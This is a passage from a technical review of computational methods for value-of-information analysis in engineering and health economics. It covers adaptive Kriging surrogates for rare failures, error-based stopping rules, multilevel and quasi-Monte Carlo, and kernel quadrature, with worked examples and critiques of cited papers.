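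Considering batches of only model runs or only measurements misses the value of combining the two. Before the owner of the machine part knows the load, a model run at 2.5 tonnes is worth almost nothing. If a measurement then shows that the load is 2.5 tonnes, the same run is worth about 0.25, because the predicted failure cost of 21.5 is close to the repair cost and could be wrong by 2 either way. The measurement can make a later run useful, so it is worth slightly more than its one-step value of 1.0. An analyst who looks only one step ahead could therefore wrongly reject it at a price of 1.0 or just above.

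Looking further ahead requires valuing every later choice as well. For one uncertain system and a known alternative, Chick and Frazier reduce the problem to a standard equation, solve it numerically once, and rescale the solution for any price or noise level. *Sequential Sampling with Economics of Selection Procedures* derives the optimal procedure for the same case and uses it to design approximate rules for several systems. Chick and Gans left open the optimal policy for several systems.

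Planning several steps ahead by direct calculation soon takes too long. With 100 options for the next model run or measurement and 100 possible results for each, a rule that looks one step ahead requires 10,000 updates of the predictions, a two-step rule 100 million and a three-step rule a trillion. If each update takes a hundred-thousandth of a second, the three rules take a tenth of a second, 17 minutes and 116 days. Seventeen minutes of planning is reasonable before a model run that takes a day, but not before one that takes a second.

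## Adaptive surrogates for rare failures, 2011–2020

When failures are rare, as in the fatigue crack problem, the structure survives in most runs at inputs drawn from the prior, and those runs do not affect the decision. Measurement results that would change the decision are also rare, because only an alarming reading persuades an owner to repair something they would otherwise leave alone. Reliability engineers, who routinely calculate small probabilities of failure, found ways to concentrate the runs on inputs where failures occur.

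### Costs attached to events

Straub (2013), in *Value of Information Analysis with Structural Reliability Methods*, restated the problem in terms that reliability engineers already used. The cost usually depends only on which of a few events occurs, such as failure within five years, so the analyst needs the probability of each event and not the full distribution of the model's output. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible events, exactly one of which will occur, and let c(a, Eᵢ) be the cost of action a if Eᵢ occurs. Then

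VoI = min over a of Σ c(a, Eᵢ) Pr(Eᵢ) − E[min over a of Σ c(a, Eᵢ) Pr(Eᵢ | y)]

where the sums run over the events and the average E runs over the possible readings y. This is the EVSI formula with events in place of states.

In Straub's example, a component with a growing crack has to last 20 years. The initial crack depth and the stress range are uncertain, and the owner can replace the component in year 0, 5, 10 or 15. Straub discounts costs, so they fall with time.

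| Event | Probability | Cost without replacement | Cost of replacing just in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure in years 0–5 | 0.00007 | 1,600,000 | 80,000 |
| Failure in years 5–10 | 0.0008 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Failure in years 10–15 | 0.0022 | 600,000 | 30,000 |
| Failure in years 15–20 | 0.0038 | 360,000 | 16,000 |
| No failure | 0.993 | 0 | 0 |

Never replacing the component has an expected cost of about 3,620, found by multiplying the first two columns of numbers row by row and adding the products. This is the best action under the prior, since even the cheapest replacement costs 16,000. An owner who knew the future would instead pay the costs in the last column, about 170 on average, so the EVPI is 3,450.

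Measuring the crack in year 5 with an error of 1 mm is worth about 1,440. Adding a measurement in year 0 raises this only to about 1,640. Better equipment would not close the gap, because a single reading would still fit many combinations of initial depth and stress.

The analyst can weight a single sample of model runs by the likelihood of a reading to find the probability of each event after that reading, as health economists do with their tables of runs. But 10,000 runs of this model contain on average only about 69 failures, with fewer than one in the first five years. Straub repeated the calculation 20 times with 10,000 runs each, and the estimates of the single measurement's value had a standard deviation of 264, or 18 per cent of the average.

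Straub considers the hardest part of a real analysis to be listing the possible actions and setting the rule for choosing among them after each reading. Engineers tend to collect information first and decide what to do with it afterward. Regulation can also limit the available actions. Kamariotis, Chatzi and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring-Supported Value Generation for Managing Structures and Infrastructure Systems*, point out that codes typically prescribe bridge inspections every two or three years, and that monitoring cannot save the cost of an inspection the owner must carry out anyway. An analysis that assumes the owner can skip that inspection overstates the value of the sensors.

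### Drawing samples around the most likely failure

To get enough failures, Straub draws inputs from a new distribution centred where failures occur. To correct for this, he weights each draw by its probability density under the prior divided by its density under the new distribution.

The centre is the most likely failure point. To find it, the analyst transforms the inputs into independent standard normal variables. Their joint density falls with distance from the origin, so the most likely failure point is the failing point closest to the origin. Straub and colleagues describe a quick approximation based on the same point. If the boundary between failure and survival is nearly straight there, the probability of failure is about Φ(−β), where β is that point's distance from the origin.

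Suppose a structure has two such inputs and fails when their sum exceeds 4.24. The closest failing point has both inputs at 2.12, at a distance of 3, and the failure probability is Φ(−3) = 0.00135. Of 10,000 draws from the prior, about 13 are failures. If the analyst centres the draws on the closest failing point, about half are failures, and a draw at that point has a weight of 0.011. The estimate then needs about 1/200 as many runs for the same precision.

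For the cracked component, Straub placed one cluster of draws around the most likely point of each of the four failure events and a fifth around the origin. With 1,000 runs, the standard deviation of the estimated value fell to 124. Straub estimates that the method needs about one-fiftieth as many runs as plain Monte Carlo for the same accuracy. With only 100 runs, the average estimate was 1,586, about 10 per cent above the result from 1,000. The difference may be chance, but noise in the estimated cost of each action also biases the result upward.

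Straub also tried a version in which a replaced component can crack again. This raised the number of events from five to 25, but the value changed by less than the random scatter because the owner replaces the component only 1 or 2 per cent of the time.

The weak point of importance sampling is the search for the most likely failure points, which takes model runs. If a structure can fail in two quite different ways and the search finds only one, few draws land near the other and the estimated probability will usually be too low. Straub adds that importance sampling becomes inefficient with many inputs, although in most applications the analyst can probably reduce them to fewer than ten.

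### Adaptive Kriging, step by step

A surrogate can remove the search. It does not have to predict the model's output accurately everywhere, as long as it puts each set of inputs on the correct side of the failure threshold. The runs should therefore go to inputs whose side is in doubt. Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, combined this idea with ordinary Monte Carlo simulation. The method works as follows:

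1. Draw a large population of input sets from the prior, for example 100,000, without running the model on them.
2. Run the model on a few of them and fit a Gaussian process to the results.
3. Give every member of the population a score U, the distance between its predicted output and the threshold, divided by the standard deviation of the prediction.
4. If the lowest score is below 2, run the model on the member that has it, refit the Gaussian process and return to step 3.
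5. Otherwise, estimate the probability of failure as the share of the population that the surrogate puts on the failure side.
6. If the estimate rests on too few failures, enlarge the population and return to step 3.

The probability that the surrogate has put a member with score U on the wrong side is Φ(−U), which is 0.5 when U is 0 and 0.023 when U is 2. Step 6 uses the relative standard error of the estimated probability p, which is √((1 − p)/(pN)) for a population of N. The usual limit is 0.05. Meeting it for the fatigue crack takes a population of about 43,000, but the surrogate evaluates nearly all of the members.

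The machine part under an uncertain load shows how the score works. The three model runs, at loads of 1, 2 and 3 tonnes, gave expected failure costs of 2, 10 and 30. The owner wants to know which loads bring the expected failure cost above the repair cost of 20.

| Load (tonnes) | Predicted cost | Standard deviation | Score | Chance of being on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 8.5 | Almost 0 |
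| 2.3 | 16.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 2.43 | 19.9 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 49% |
| 2.5 | 21.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 22% |
| 4 | 24.3 | 8.3 | 0.5 | 30% |

The method makes the next run at about 2.43 tonnes. Suppose that run gives a cost of 18. The load at which the owner should start repairing rises to about 2.52 tonnes, and the standard deviation at 2.5 tonnes falls from 2.0 to about 0.1. The share of loads with a score below 2 falls from about 16 per cent to about 1 per cent. One well-placed run has this much effect only because the Gaussian process assumes that the cost varies smoothly with the load.

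This rule takes much less computation than the knowledge gradient, because it doesn't require working out what each possible result would lead to. But the score doesn't depend on the decision, so a run with a score near zero can be worthless to an owner whose choice is already clear, as the fourth model run was at the end of the previous section's comparison with a measurement. The score also doesn't depend on how common an input is. A load of 4 tonnes has a lower score than one of 2.5 tonnes, although only about three loads in 100,000 are that heavy.

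EGRA, an earlier method than Echard and colleagues' AK-MCS, also chose runs near the failure boundary. According to *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021), a survey and benchmark of such methods, EGRA estimates the probability of failure only after adding all its runs, while AK-MCS estimates it as it adds them, which greatly reduces the computation.

### Deciding when the surrogate is good enough

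The threshold score of 2 is not directly tied to the accuracy of the failure probability. In *REAK*, Wang and Shafieezadeh (2020) argue that earlier researchers set such thresholds arbitrarily, and often very strictly to be safe, so the method keeps running the model after the estimate has stopped improving. They instead calculate how many members of the population the surrogate could have misclassified as safe or failing.

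Each member has its own chance of being on the wrong side, Φ(−U). Adding these chances over the predicted failures gives the expected number of false failures, and adding them over the predicted survivors gives the expected number of missed ones. The analyst takes a high value of each number, one that chance would seldom exceed, and calls them F and M. If the surrogate predicts N failures, the true number should lie between N − F and N + M, and the largest relative error is

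maximum error = the larger of N/(N − F) − 1 and 1 − N/(N + M)

Training stops when this falls below a limit that the analyst chooses, such as 5 per cent.

Suppose a surrogate predicts 1,000 failures in a population of 100,000. Fifty predicted failures and 100 predicted survivors have a score of 1, and the rest are beyond doubt. About 8 of those failures and 16 of those survivors are probably misclassified, with high estimates of 13 and 23. Using the high estimates, the true number of failures is between 987 and 1,023, so the error is at most about 2 per cent. Training stops here under the bound, whereas the original rule would require more runs because some scores are below 2.

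The original rule can also stop too early. Suppose a surrogate predicts 500 failures in a population of a million, and 20,000 of the predicted survivors have a score of exactly 2. The lowest score is 2 and the relative standard error is 0.045, so AK-MCS accepts the estimate. But each of those 20,000 has a 2.3 per cent chance of being misclassified, so we would expect about 455 missed failures, nearly as many as the surrogate predicted.

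Wang and Shafieezadeh also add the least likely inputs gradually, so that early runs do not go to cases like the 4-tonne load. On four examples, their method needed up to 50 per cent fewer runs than AK-MCS and a rival method. *REAK* derives the bound from a normal approximation. *Error-based stopping criterion for the combined adaptive Kriging and importance sampling method* (2021) extends this kind of stopping rule to methods that draw their population around the failures.

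The bound is optimistic because it treats the surrogate's errors at different members as independent. The 100 doubtful survivors in the first example may all have similar inputs, in which case the surrogate would be wrong about nearly all of them or almost none, with a 16 per cent chance of missing about 100 failures.

Other researchers decide when to stop by checking whether the estimate has settled. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (2017) calculates the failure probability with confidence values and checks whether it has converged. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026), which applies the method to power grids, stops when the last several estimates differ by less than a set proportion.

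None of these rules can detect a second region of failures if the surrogate predicts safe outputs there with a small standard deviation, because the scores in that region are high and the rules place no runs there. As late as November 2026, *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* reported unconservative estimates, meaning failure probabilities that are too low, when training misses a failure mode.

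### One surrogate for several kinds of failure

Chi Zhang, Wang and Shafieezadeh brought adaptive Kriging into value-of-information analysis in *Value of Information Analysis via Active Learning and Knowledge Sharing*. A decision often involves several failure events, each with its own cost, and the events may change with the action. Zhang and colleagues fit the surrogate to the physical response, such as the deflection of a bridge, and compare its predictions with as many thresholds as they need, which avoids training a separate surrogate for each event.

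This has a second advantage when engineers measure the same response. In a load test, they put a known load on the bridge and measure how far it sags. To update the probabilities, the analyst needs the deflection that each member of the population would show in the test, and the surrogate can predict it. A surrogate that only distinguished failure from survival could not provide those deflections.

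Each member has one score per event, because its predicted deflection is at a different distance from each threshold. The analyst next runs the model at the member with the lowest score for any event whose error bound has not yet fallen below the limit, then refits the shared surrogate.

Sharing one surrogate works well only if the events are about equally likely. A rare event needs a large population, which contains many unlikely inputs. A common event doesn't need these inputs, and they slow the surrogate's training for that event. Zhang and colleagues therefore sort the events into groups of similar probability and train one surrogate for each group, beginning with the rarest because it usually takes the most runs. The runs made for one group become the starting runs for the next, so all the later groups benefit from them.

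Once every group has met its error limit, the analyst calculates the value of the load test as in Straub's formulation, using the surrogate's predictions instead of running the model again.

### The truss bridge

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 24 m bridge made of steel bars. Its ten uncertain inputs are six loads and the stiffness and cross-sectional area of two groups of bars. The bridge needs a $220,000 repair if it sags more than 9 cm at mid-span and a $920,000 replacement if it sags more than 11 cm. The owner can do nothing, lower the risk by strengthening the bars with steel plates for $120,000, or remove the risk by rehabilitating the bridge for $400,000. Before choosing, the owner could pay for a load test.

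| Method | Average estimate of the test's value | Standard deviation over 20 repeats | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | $1,629 | $309 | About 1,010,000 |
| Adaptive surrogate | $1,588 | $221 | 321 on average (268 to 381) |

If each run took a minute, the surrogate's runs would take a little over five hours and the Monte Carlo runs nearly two years. Zhang and colleagues assume that the load test costs $2,000. Both averages of the test's value are below that price, so the owner should not buy it.

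In another comparison on two of the events, repeated 50 times, separate surrogates needed 337 runs on average. Passing 50 of the first surrogate's runs to the second reduced this to 276, passing all of them reduced it to 244, and a single shared surrogate needed 235. Most of the saving therefore comes from reusing the runs, and merging the surrogates adds little.

Two established methods failed on this bridge. Straub's importance sampling needed accurate estimates of the most likely failure points, which Zhang and colleagues report were not available. This is surprising for a truss whose deflection varies smoothly with ten inputs, and they give no details of how they searched for the points.

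AK-MCS stopped running the model after the 12 initial runs. The surrogate predicted that no member of the population would fail, so the estimated probability of failure was zero, and every score was at least 2. Step 6 enlarged the population, the scores were again all above 2, and the method repeated this loop indefinitely.

The error bound avoids the loop because it compares possible misclassifications with the number of predicted failures. If the surrogate predicts no failures in a population of 100,000 and every member has a score of 3, it has probably missed about 135 failures. Because it predicted none, the error is 100 per cent and training continues. More initial runs might also have helped AK-MCS. According to Wang and Shafieezadeh, EGRA begins with (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 runs for n inputs, which would be 66 for this bridge instead of 12. In the power-grid application, the score U reportedly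 remains effective when the initial runs contain no failures. The fault on the bridge was in the stopping rule, since a run at the lowest score would still have been a sensible next step.

### How much the bridge result proves

The surrogate saves fewer runs than the comparison with a million suggests. Zhang and colleagues used the million runs to estimate the failure probabilities precisely and only 10,000 to estimate the value of the test. Since Monte Carlo error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, about 20,000 runs should match the surrogate's standard deviation of $221. On that basis, the surrogate cuts the number of runs by a factor of about 60, close to what Straub obtained with importance sampling on a problem with two inputs.

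The two averages differ by 2.5 per cent, which Zhang and colleagues present as the method's error. With 20 repeats, each average has a standard error of $50 to $70, so the results are consistent with a true difference of 10 per cent in either direction. An analyst would normally do the calculation once, and would recommend the test if the estimate were above $2,000. If the estimates are roughly normal, that would happen with about 3 per cent of single surrogate estimates and 12 per cent of single Monte Carlo estimates. Part of this scatter comes from the random choice of population and readings, and the analyst can reduce it without new model runs by evaluating the surrogate on a larger population and more readings.

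More seriously, the paper's dollar figures are inconsistent. The text puts the cost of a structural failure at $920,000, but the table of costs lists only $220,000 when the owner has done nothing, the same as for a minor failure. If this is a misprint, the result stands. If the calculation used the table, it understated the value of the test, because preventing a structural failure would save more than the calculation assumed.

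With the table's costs, strengthening the bridge saves at most $220,000 − $120,000 = $100,000, so a value of $1,629 means that at least 1.6 per cent of tests lead the owner to strengthen it. In those cases the probability of failure must be at least 120/220, or 55 per cent. The paper gives a 4.6 per cent probability of sagging past 9 cm and 3.8 per cent past 11 cm, so about four failures in five are structural, and each of these should cost $700,000 more. By this rough estimate, the correction adds about 0.016 × 0.55 × 0.8 × $700,000, or roughly $5,000, to the test's value, and the test would be well worth its $2,000 cost.

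The probabilities also look doubtful. The plates add about 3 per cent to the area of the bars, yet the stated probability of structural failure falls from 3.8 to 0.44 per cent. The comparison between the two methods should still hold despite these errors if both used the same costs and probabilities, but the advice not to test the bridge is unreliable.

Chávez and Henrion fitted linear regressions to model runs for VoI analysis in 1994, and Oakley used emulators in 2009. Straub and colleagues credit Oakley and co-authors with surrogate methods for both the EVPPI and the EVSI. Zhang and colleagues describe their 2020 work as the first surrogate-based framework for VoI analysis, but its new elements were choosing runs near several failure thresholds at once and using one surrogate for both the failures and the measurement.

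The stopping rule controls the error in the probability of failure before the test, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a rule based on the posterior error could make the VoI more accurate. Suppose that 1,000 members of a population of 100,000 are failures and the surrogate misses 20 of them. The prior error is 2 per cent, within the 5 per cent limit. But the missed members are mostly just past the threshold, and a worrying reading in the load test puts much of the weight on such members. Suppose the weight falls evenly on 100 members, of which 35 are failures, including the 20 missed ones. The surrogate then gives a probability of failure of 15 per cent instead of 35 per cent, so an owner who should repair above 20 per cent would not repair the structure.

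The rule also does not check the surrogate's predictions for the load test. The adaptive runs cluster around deflections of 9 and 11 cm, but most bridges in the population would sag less than that under the test load, and errors at these smaller deflections distort the weights. An analyst can guard against both problems by continuing to add runs after the bound is satisfied and recalculating the VoI each time, until the changes are too small to affect the purchase. Later methods also choose more carefully which measurement outcomes to simulate.

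## Reaching the same accuracy with fewer samples, 2016–2026

A surrogate saves model runs but adds an error that is hard to measure. Another group of methods keeps the original model and the double averaging of nested simulation, and saves runs by choosing the draws differently or combining their results better. Mathematicians compare these methods by how fast the number of runs must grow as the acceptable error shrinks.

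### Runs needed for a given error

Let Δ be the typical (root-mean-square) error the analyst will accept. For an ordinary average, the number of runs grows as Δ⁻², so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs. Nested simulation also has to reduce the bias from its inner loop. The random error depends mainly on the number of outer draws, which must grow as Δ⁻². The bias is usually inversely proportional to the number of inner draws, which must therefore grow as Δ⁻¹. Each outer draw needs its own inner loop, so the total number of runs grows as Δ⁻³.

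In unfavourable cases the bias falls only as one over the square root of the number of inner draws, and the total number of draws grows as Δ⁻⁴. Learning about the machine part's weld is one of these cases, because half of all parts have a faulty weld, and for those parts repairing and doing nothing cost exactly the same. The true value of learning about the weld is zero, but 100 inner draws give an average estimate of 0.8, and reducing that to 0.1 takes 6,400 inner draws.

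Chen, Naslidnyk and Briol (2025), in *Nested Expectations with Kernel Quadrature*, compare these rates with those of newer methods.

| Method | Runs for error Δ | Runs at Δ = 0.01 | Factor for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested simulation, unfavourable case | Δ⁻⁴ | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Nested simulation, usual case | Δ⁻³ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Quasi-Monte Carlo in both loops | Δ⁻²·⁵ | 100,000 | 316 |
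| Multilevel Monte Carlo | Δ⁻² | 10,000 | 100 |
| Nested kernel quadrature | Depends on the model | A few hundred to a few thousand, if the model is smooth and has few inputs | Depends on the model |

The counts leave out the constant that multiplies each rate, and when few runs are available the constant can matter more than the rate. If nested simulation takes Δ⁻³ runs and a method with a better rate takes 50 × Δ⁻², the second method takes fewer runs only for errors below 0.02. At an error of 0.1, it takes 5,000 runs and nested simulation takes 1,000.

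The division of runs between the loops also affects how fast the error falls. In *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2018, first posted in 2016), Goda finds that the best division puts more draws in the outer loop than in the inner one. When the bias falls in proportion to the inner draws, a budget of a million runs should go to about 10,000 outer draws with 100 inner draws each. Brennan and colleagues had recommended the opposite, based on their experiments. With the best division, halving the error takes eight times as many runs, compared with 16 times for equal numbers in both loops and four times for an ordinary average. Goda concludes that no division of the runs lets standard nested simulation match an ordinary average.

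### Spreading the draws evenly

Random draws cluster and leave gaps. Quasi-Monte Carlo replaces them with points that a formula spreads evenly over the possible inputs. For a single input, the points can be equally spaced percentiles. For example, the load on the machine part has about a 19 per cent chance of exceeding 2.43 tonnes, the level above which the owner should repair the part. Estimating this chance from 100 random loads gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the analyst cuts the distribution into 100 equally likely slices and takes the middle of each, the estimate is within half a percentage point of the true value. With several inputs, analysts use constructions such as Sobol sequences, which put nearly equal numbers of points into equal parts of the input space.

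Fang and colleagues used evenly spread points for the EVPPI, but only in the outer loop. The inner loop needs only enough draws to limit the bias, and a more precise inner average would barely reduce the total error. They estimate that the outer draws then need to grow only as about Δ⁻¹, so the total grows as about Δ⁻². The rate of Δ⁻²·⁵ in the table applies to evenly spread points in both loops. Chen and colleagues credit it to Bartuska and colleagues (2023), whose proof assumes a smooth function of the inner average. The minimum over actions isn't smooth, because it has a corner wherever the best action changes.

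Since a formula fixes the points, repeating the calculation gives the same answer and no measure of the error. Fang and colleagues therefore scramble the points at random 8 to 32 times and compare the resulting estimates. The spread of these estimates measures the random error but not the bias from the inner loop. They had to estimate that bias with multilevel Monte Carlo.

### Multilevel Monte Carlo

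Multilevel Monte Carlo starts with a badly biased estimate that takes little computation, then adds a series of corrections. Learning whether the metal of the machine part is poor is worth 6, but an estimate that uses one inner draw for each outer draw averages 8, the EVPI. The single inner draw settles whether the weld is faulty, so the analyst chooses an action as if the part's condition were certain. With more inner draws, the estimate falls towards 6.

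| Inner draws per outer draw | Average estimate of the EVPPI | Change from the row above | Share of outer draws that contribute to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | | |
| 2 | 7 | −1 | 10% |
| 4 | 6.25 | −0.75 | 7.5% |
| 8 | 6.063 | −0.187 | 2.3% |
| 16 | 6.006 | −0.057 | 1.4% |

The last estimate equals the first plus all the changes. This identity is called a telescoping sum, and it lets the analyst estimate each change separately with its own number of outer draws:

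1. Estimate the EVPI from a large number of single draws.
2. For the next level, draw a new value of the inputs to be learned and two sets of the remaining inputs. Run the model for both sets and calculate the correction.
3. Repeat this for many outer draws and average the corrections.
4. Double the number of inner draws, reduce the number of outer draws, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Stop when the remaining bias is small compared with Δ, and subtract all the average corrections from the EVPI.

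To calculate a correction, the analyst splits the inner draws into two halves. Let c̄(a) be the average cost of action a over all the draws, and c̄₁(a) and c̄₂(a) its averages over each half. Then

correction = min over a of c̄(a) − ½ × [min over a of c̄₁(a) + min over a of c̄₂(a)]

Suppose the metal is poor and the analyst draws four welds. If the first half contains one faulty weld and the second half two, doing nothing costs 50 on average in the first half, 100 in the second and 75 overall. Repairing costs 20 and is the best action every time, so the correction is 20 − ½ × (20 + 20) = 0. If the first half has no faulty welds and the second half has one, the average costs of doing nothing are 0, 50 and 25. Doing nothing is then best in the first half, but repairing is best in the second half and overall, so the correction is 20 − ½ × (0 + 20) = 10.

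The correction is zero when both halves lead to the same action, because the average cost of that action over all the draws is the mean of its averages over the halves. Giles and Goda (2018), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, call this correction antithetic and show why it saves so much computing. With M inner draws, the averages have errors of about 1/√M. The halves usually lead to different actions only when two actions are within that distance of a tie, and the share of outer draws where this happens also shrinks as 1/√M. The average correction therefore falls as 1/M, and its variance falls as M^−1.5.

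Doubling M doubles the number of runs per outer draw but divides the variance by 2.8. The best plan then uses about 58 per cent fewer outer draws at each new level, so each level needs about 16 per cent fewer runs than the one before. However many levels the analyst adds, the total stays below about six times the number of runs in the first correction. The number of runs therefore grows only as Δ⁻², as for an ordinary average.

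Giles and Goda assume in their proof that outer draws rarely fall close to a tie, and that the costs of the actions separate at least in proportion to the distance from it. The first assumption fails in the weld example, where half of all outer draws are exactly at a tie. Without these assumptions, the number of runs grows only slightly faster, as Δ⁻² times the square of log Δ, and the multilevel method's advantage over nested simulation can be larger. When the two actions separated quickly, the multilevel method was more than 50 times as efficient at an error of 0.0001. When they stayed almost tied over a wider range, it was about 3,000 times as efficient, because nested simulation got much worse and the multilevel method only a little worse.

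Giles and Goda also applied the method to Brennan and colleagues' two-drug model. They needed 22 to 41 million samples to reach an error of £1, depending on which inputs were to be learned. Nested simulation needed about ten times as many. They valued learning the response rates at £248 a patient and learning the durations of response at £538.

Few decisions need such accuracy. If the Δ⁻² rule also holds for larger errors, the multilevel method would need about 160,000 samples to reach an error of £16 on the response rates. The regressions that Strong and colleagues fitted to the same model had standard errors of about this size with 10,000 runs.

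Stopping at a finite number of inner draws leaves some bias. Goda removes it by choosing a level at random for each outer draw, using probabilities the analyst sets, and dividing the correction by that level's probability. If the analyst chooses the level with four inner draws a quarter of the time, for example, each correction at that level is multiplied by four. On average, the result equals the sum of all the corrections, including those at levels that take too much computation to calculate often.

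### From the EVPPI to a real study

A method for the EVSI has the further problem that the inner draws should come from the posterior, which is often hard to sample. Hironaka, Giles and colleagues (2019), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information*, avoid this by writing the posterior average as a ratio of two prior averages:

E[c(a, x) | y] = E[c(a, x) × p(y | x)] / E[p(y | x)]

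The analyst draws inputs from the prior, weights each by the likelihood of the simulated result, and doubles the number of draws at each level, as before. Importance sampling from a table of runs uses the same weighting, but here the multilevel corrections control the bias.

The halves no longer cancel exactly. Suppose one half has a total weight of 1 and an average cost of 10, and the other has a total weight of 3 and an average cost of 30. The weighted average over all the draws is 25, while the mean of the two halves is 20, so the correction is not zero even if the same action is best in both halves. Hironaka and colleagues still prove, under their assumptions, that the number of samples grows only as Δ⁻².

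As with a table of runs, the weighting works poorly when the measurement is precise. In that case, Hironaka and colleagues recommend drawing the inputs from an approximation to the posterior and adjusting the weights. How well this works depends on how good the approximation is.

### Multilevel and quasi-Monte Carlo against regression

Fang and colleagues compared the methods on a model of the choice between no treatment, cognitive behavioural therapy and antidepressants for depression. The table gives the number of samples, in millions, that each method needed for an error of 0.5 in the EVPPI per patient.

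| Inputs to learn | EVPPI | Nested simulation | Multilevel | Quasi-Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of recovery and relapse (6 inputs) | 275 | 15.1 | 26.9 | 5.6 |
| Costs and quality of life (6 inputs) | 287 | 13.0 | 22.9 | 5.1 |
| Effects of therapy (2 inputs) | 7 | 787.2 | 109.9 | 8.2 |
| Effects of antidepressants (2 inputs) | 1 | 78.9 | 61.9 | 6.2 |

For the two groups of six inputs, the multilevel method needed more samples than plain nested simulation, so its better convergence rate had not yet made up for its larger constant. It saved samples only for the treatment effects, which are correlated, and it saved the most where nested simulation was slowest. Quasi-Monte Carlo needed the fewest samples throughout, but its figures hold only if the analyst already knows how many inner draws to make.

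Each method then got about the same computing time, enough for 50,000 samples with the simulation methods and 7,500 with Gaussian process regression. The regression estimated the value of learning the probabilities at 322, against a reference value of 275. It estimated the value of learning the costs and quality of life at 557, against 287, with a reported standard error of only 0.8. Multilevel simulation gave 275 and 285 for these two values, and plain nested simulation gave 274 and 287. For the effects of therapy, where the value was about 7, the regression was closest at 12, while the simulation methods gave between 22 and 45.

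The estimate of 557 is alarming because the reported error did not reveal the problem. It is close to the model's entire EVPI of 575, which would mean that learning the costs and quality-of-life values is worth almost as much as learning every parameter. The fault lies in this particular fit, not in regression itself. An ordinary linear regression would have had the right shape, because each treatment's expected net benefit is a linear function of the six costs and quality-of-life values once the probabilities are averaged out. A related regression that gave 547 also failed its diagnostic plots, so checking those plots would have warned an analyst.

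Unlike regression, both simulation methods need new model runs and draws of the remaining inputs given the learned ones. Fang and colleagues had only a sample from the joint distribution of the correlated treatment effects, so they assumed the distribution was normal. They suggest quasi-Monte Carlo for simple models and multilevel Monte Carlo for complex ones with many correlated inputs, but they make no firm recommendation because their evidence came from only two models.

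The price of the study determines how accurate the estimate has to be. In one model comparing drugs that prevent strokes, 50,000 samples valued a trial at £8.69 million for all future patients, with a standard error of £2.27 million. The 95 per cent interval runs from about £4.25 million to £13.14 million. If the trial cost £3 million, even the lower end would exceed the price, and more computing would be pointless. If it cost £8 million, the price would fall inside the interval, and the estimate would not settle whether to run the trial.

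### Weighted averages for smooth models

Unlike multilevel Monte Carlo, kernel quadrature uses the fact that similar inputs often give similar outputs. It gives each run a weight that depends on where the run's inputs lie. This is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian process to the runs and averaging its predictions exactly over the distribution of the inputs.

The three runs of the machine-part model, at loads of 1, 2 and 3 tonnes, gave costs of 2, 10 and 30. With the same Gaussian process as before and a load distributed around 2 tonnes, the weights are 0.15, 0.71 and 0.15. The run at 2 tonnes gets the largest weight because most loads are close to it. The analyst applies the weights to the differences between the costs and the average level of 14. The estimate is 14 − 0.15 × 12 − 0.71 × 4 + 0.15 × 16, or about 11.75, compared with 14 for the plain average of the three costs.

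Chen and colleagues' nested kernel quadrature uses weights of this kind in both loops. For each outer draw, the analyst estimates the expected cost of every action as a weighted average of the inner runs and records the lowest estimate. The analyst then averages the recorded costs over the outer draws, using a second set of weights. Nested simulation is the special case with equal weights in each loop.

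Suppose the inner average is over d₁ inputs and the outer average over d₂, and the functions have roughly s₁ derivatives in the inner inputs and s₂ in the outer ones. The number of runs needed for an error of Δ grows as Δ to the power −(d₁/s₁ + d₂/s₂), apart from logarithmic factors. With one input in each loop and two derivatives, the exponent is −(½ + ½) = −1, so an error of 0.01 takes about 100 runs, ten in each loop. With four inputs in each loop and three derivatives, the exponent is about −2.7, which is worse than for multilevel Monte Carlo. Chen and colleagues found in a synthetic test that the method's large advantage over nested simulation in one dimension shrank as they added inputs.

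The theorem for kernel quadrature does not cover value of information. It requires the function applied to the inner average to have several bounded derivatives, and the minimum over actions has a corner wherever two actions tie for best. The method can still work well in practice. One test from finance had one input in each loop and used the larger of the expected loss and zero, which creates the same kind of corner as a choice between two actions. The measured exponent was −1.90 for kernel quadrature, −2.74 for nested simulation with quasi-random points, and −2.97 for plain nested simulation. Kernel quadrature's exponent is barely better than the −2 that theory gives for multilevel Monte Carlo, but its errors in the test were smaller than the multilevel method's, so much of its advantage probably comes from a better constant.

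Their health test uses the two-drug model, with 17 inputs that stay unknown and two to be learned. Over 100 repetitions, kernel quadrature had the smallest average error at every budget. Seventeen inputs would normally be too many for this method, but the model only adds and multiplies its inputs, so its output is infinitely smooth.

The errors in this test are measured from a true EVPPI of 538, which Chen and colleagues take from Giles and Goda. In Giles and Goda's paper, 538 is the value of learning how long patients respond to the drugs. Chen and colleagues instead label the two learned inputs as the probabilities of responding, and Giles and Goda put the value of learning those at 248. If the label is a mistake, the comparison still holds. If the calculation did use the probabilities, the errors are measured from the wrong number and the ranking means little. *MiniMMD*, a doctoral thesis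 by Chen (2026) with a chapter on the same method, cites gains in synthetic tests and in Bayesian optimisation as the evidence for the method's accuracy, and does not repeat the claim about health economics.

Finding the weights means solving a system of equations as large as the number of draws in each loop. This takes negligible time compared with running a slow model, but it can take longer than running a fast one. However, Chen explains that an analyst who reuses the same evenly distributed points can calculate the weights once and store them.

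### Two formulas with different errors

The methods so far reduce the number of runs across both loops. Friedli and colleagues look only at the outer average over possible measurement results. They compare two formulas for the VoI, both common in engineering, which always have the same true value:

A: VoI = E[ E[c(a₀, x) | y] − min over a of E[c(a, x) | y] ]

B: VoI = E[c(a₀, x)] − E[ min over a of E[c(a, x) | y] ]

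where a₀ is the prior-optimal action and y the result. Formula B is Raiffa and Schlaifer's definition of the EVSI, and formula A averages the value that they give to each single result, which is the saving it brings.

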